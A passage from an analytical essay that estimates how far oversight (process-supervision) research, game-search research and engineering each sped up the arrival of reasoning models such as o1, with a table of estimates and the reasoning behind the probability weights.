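| Oversight | 12 days | 1 month | 3 months |
| Game search | 5 weeks | 3 months | 6 months |
| Engineering | 5 weeks | 7 months | 12 months |

The low estimates assume that base models determined when reasoning models arrived and that the groups had a two-year head start. The estimates could be even lower if a group's researchers would have joined the other groups had their own not existed.

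Each central estimate is the chance that a group supplied the decisive step, multiplied by the time the others would have needed without it. In the model, that time is 9.6 months without oversight and 12 months without game search or without engineering. The chances are based on the history. Oversight gets a 1 in 10 chance because, although process-supervision researchers helped build o1, Hunter Lightman remembers o1's method beating his team's earlier systems. Game search gets 1 in 4, mainly because Brown kept pressing his colleagues to let models think longer. Engineering gets 6 in 10 because the published recipes consist mostly of engineering methods. The remaining 1 in 20 goes to everyone else.

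The high estimates raise the chances to 1 in 4 for oversight, 1 in 2 for game search and certainty for engineering, and assume the others would have needed a year in every case. Each is a separate upper limit, so the three chances can't all be right at once.

An estimate of a full year for oversight research is defensible only if o1 depended on something from that research that nobody else could have replaced in less than a year. OpenAI hasn't published enough to rule this out. But DeepSeek matched o1 within four months without rewarding individual steps, so that contribution would have to be something other than a PRM, such as an idea or an argument that DeepSeek could pick up just from seeing that o1 worked.
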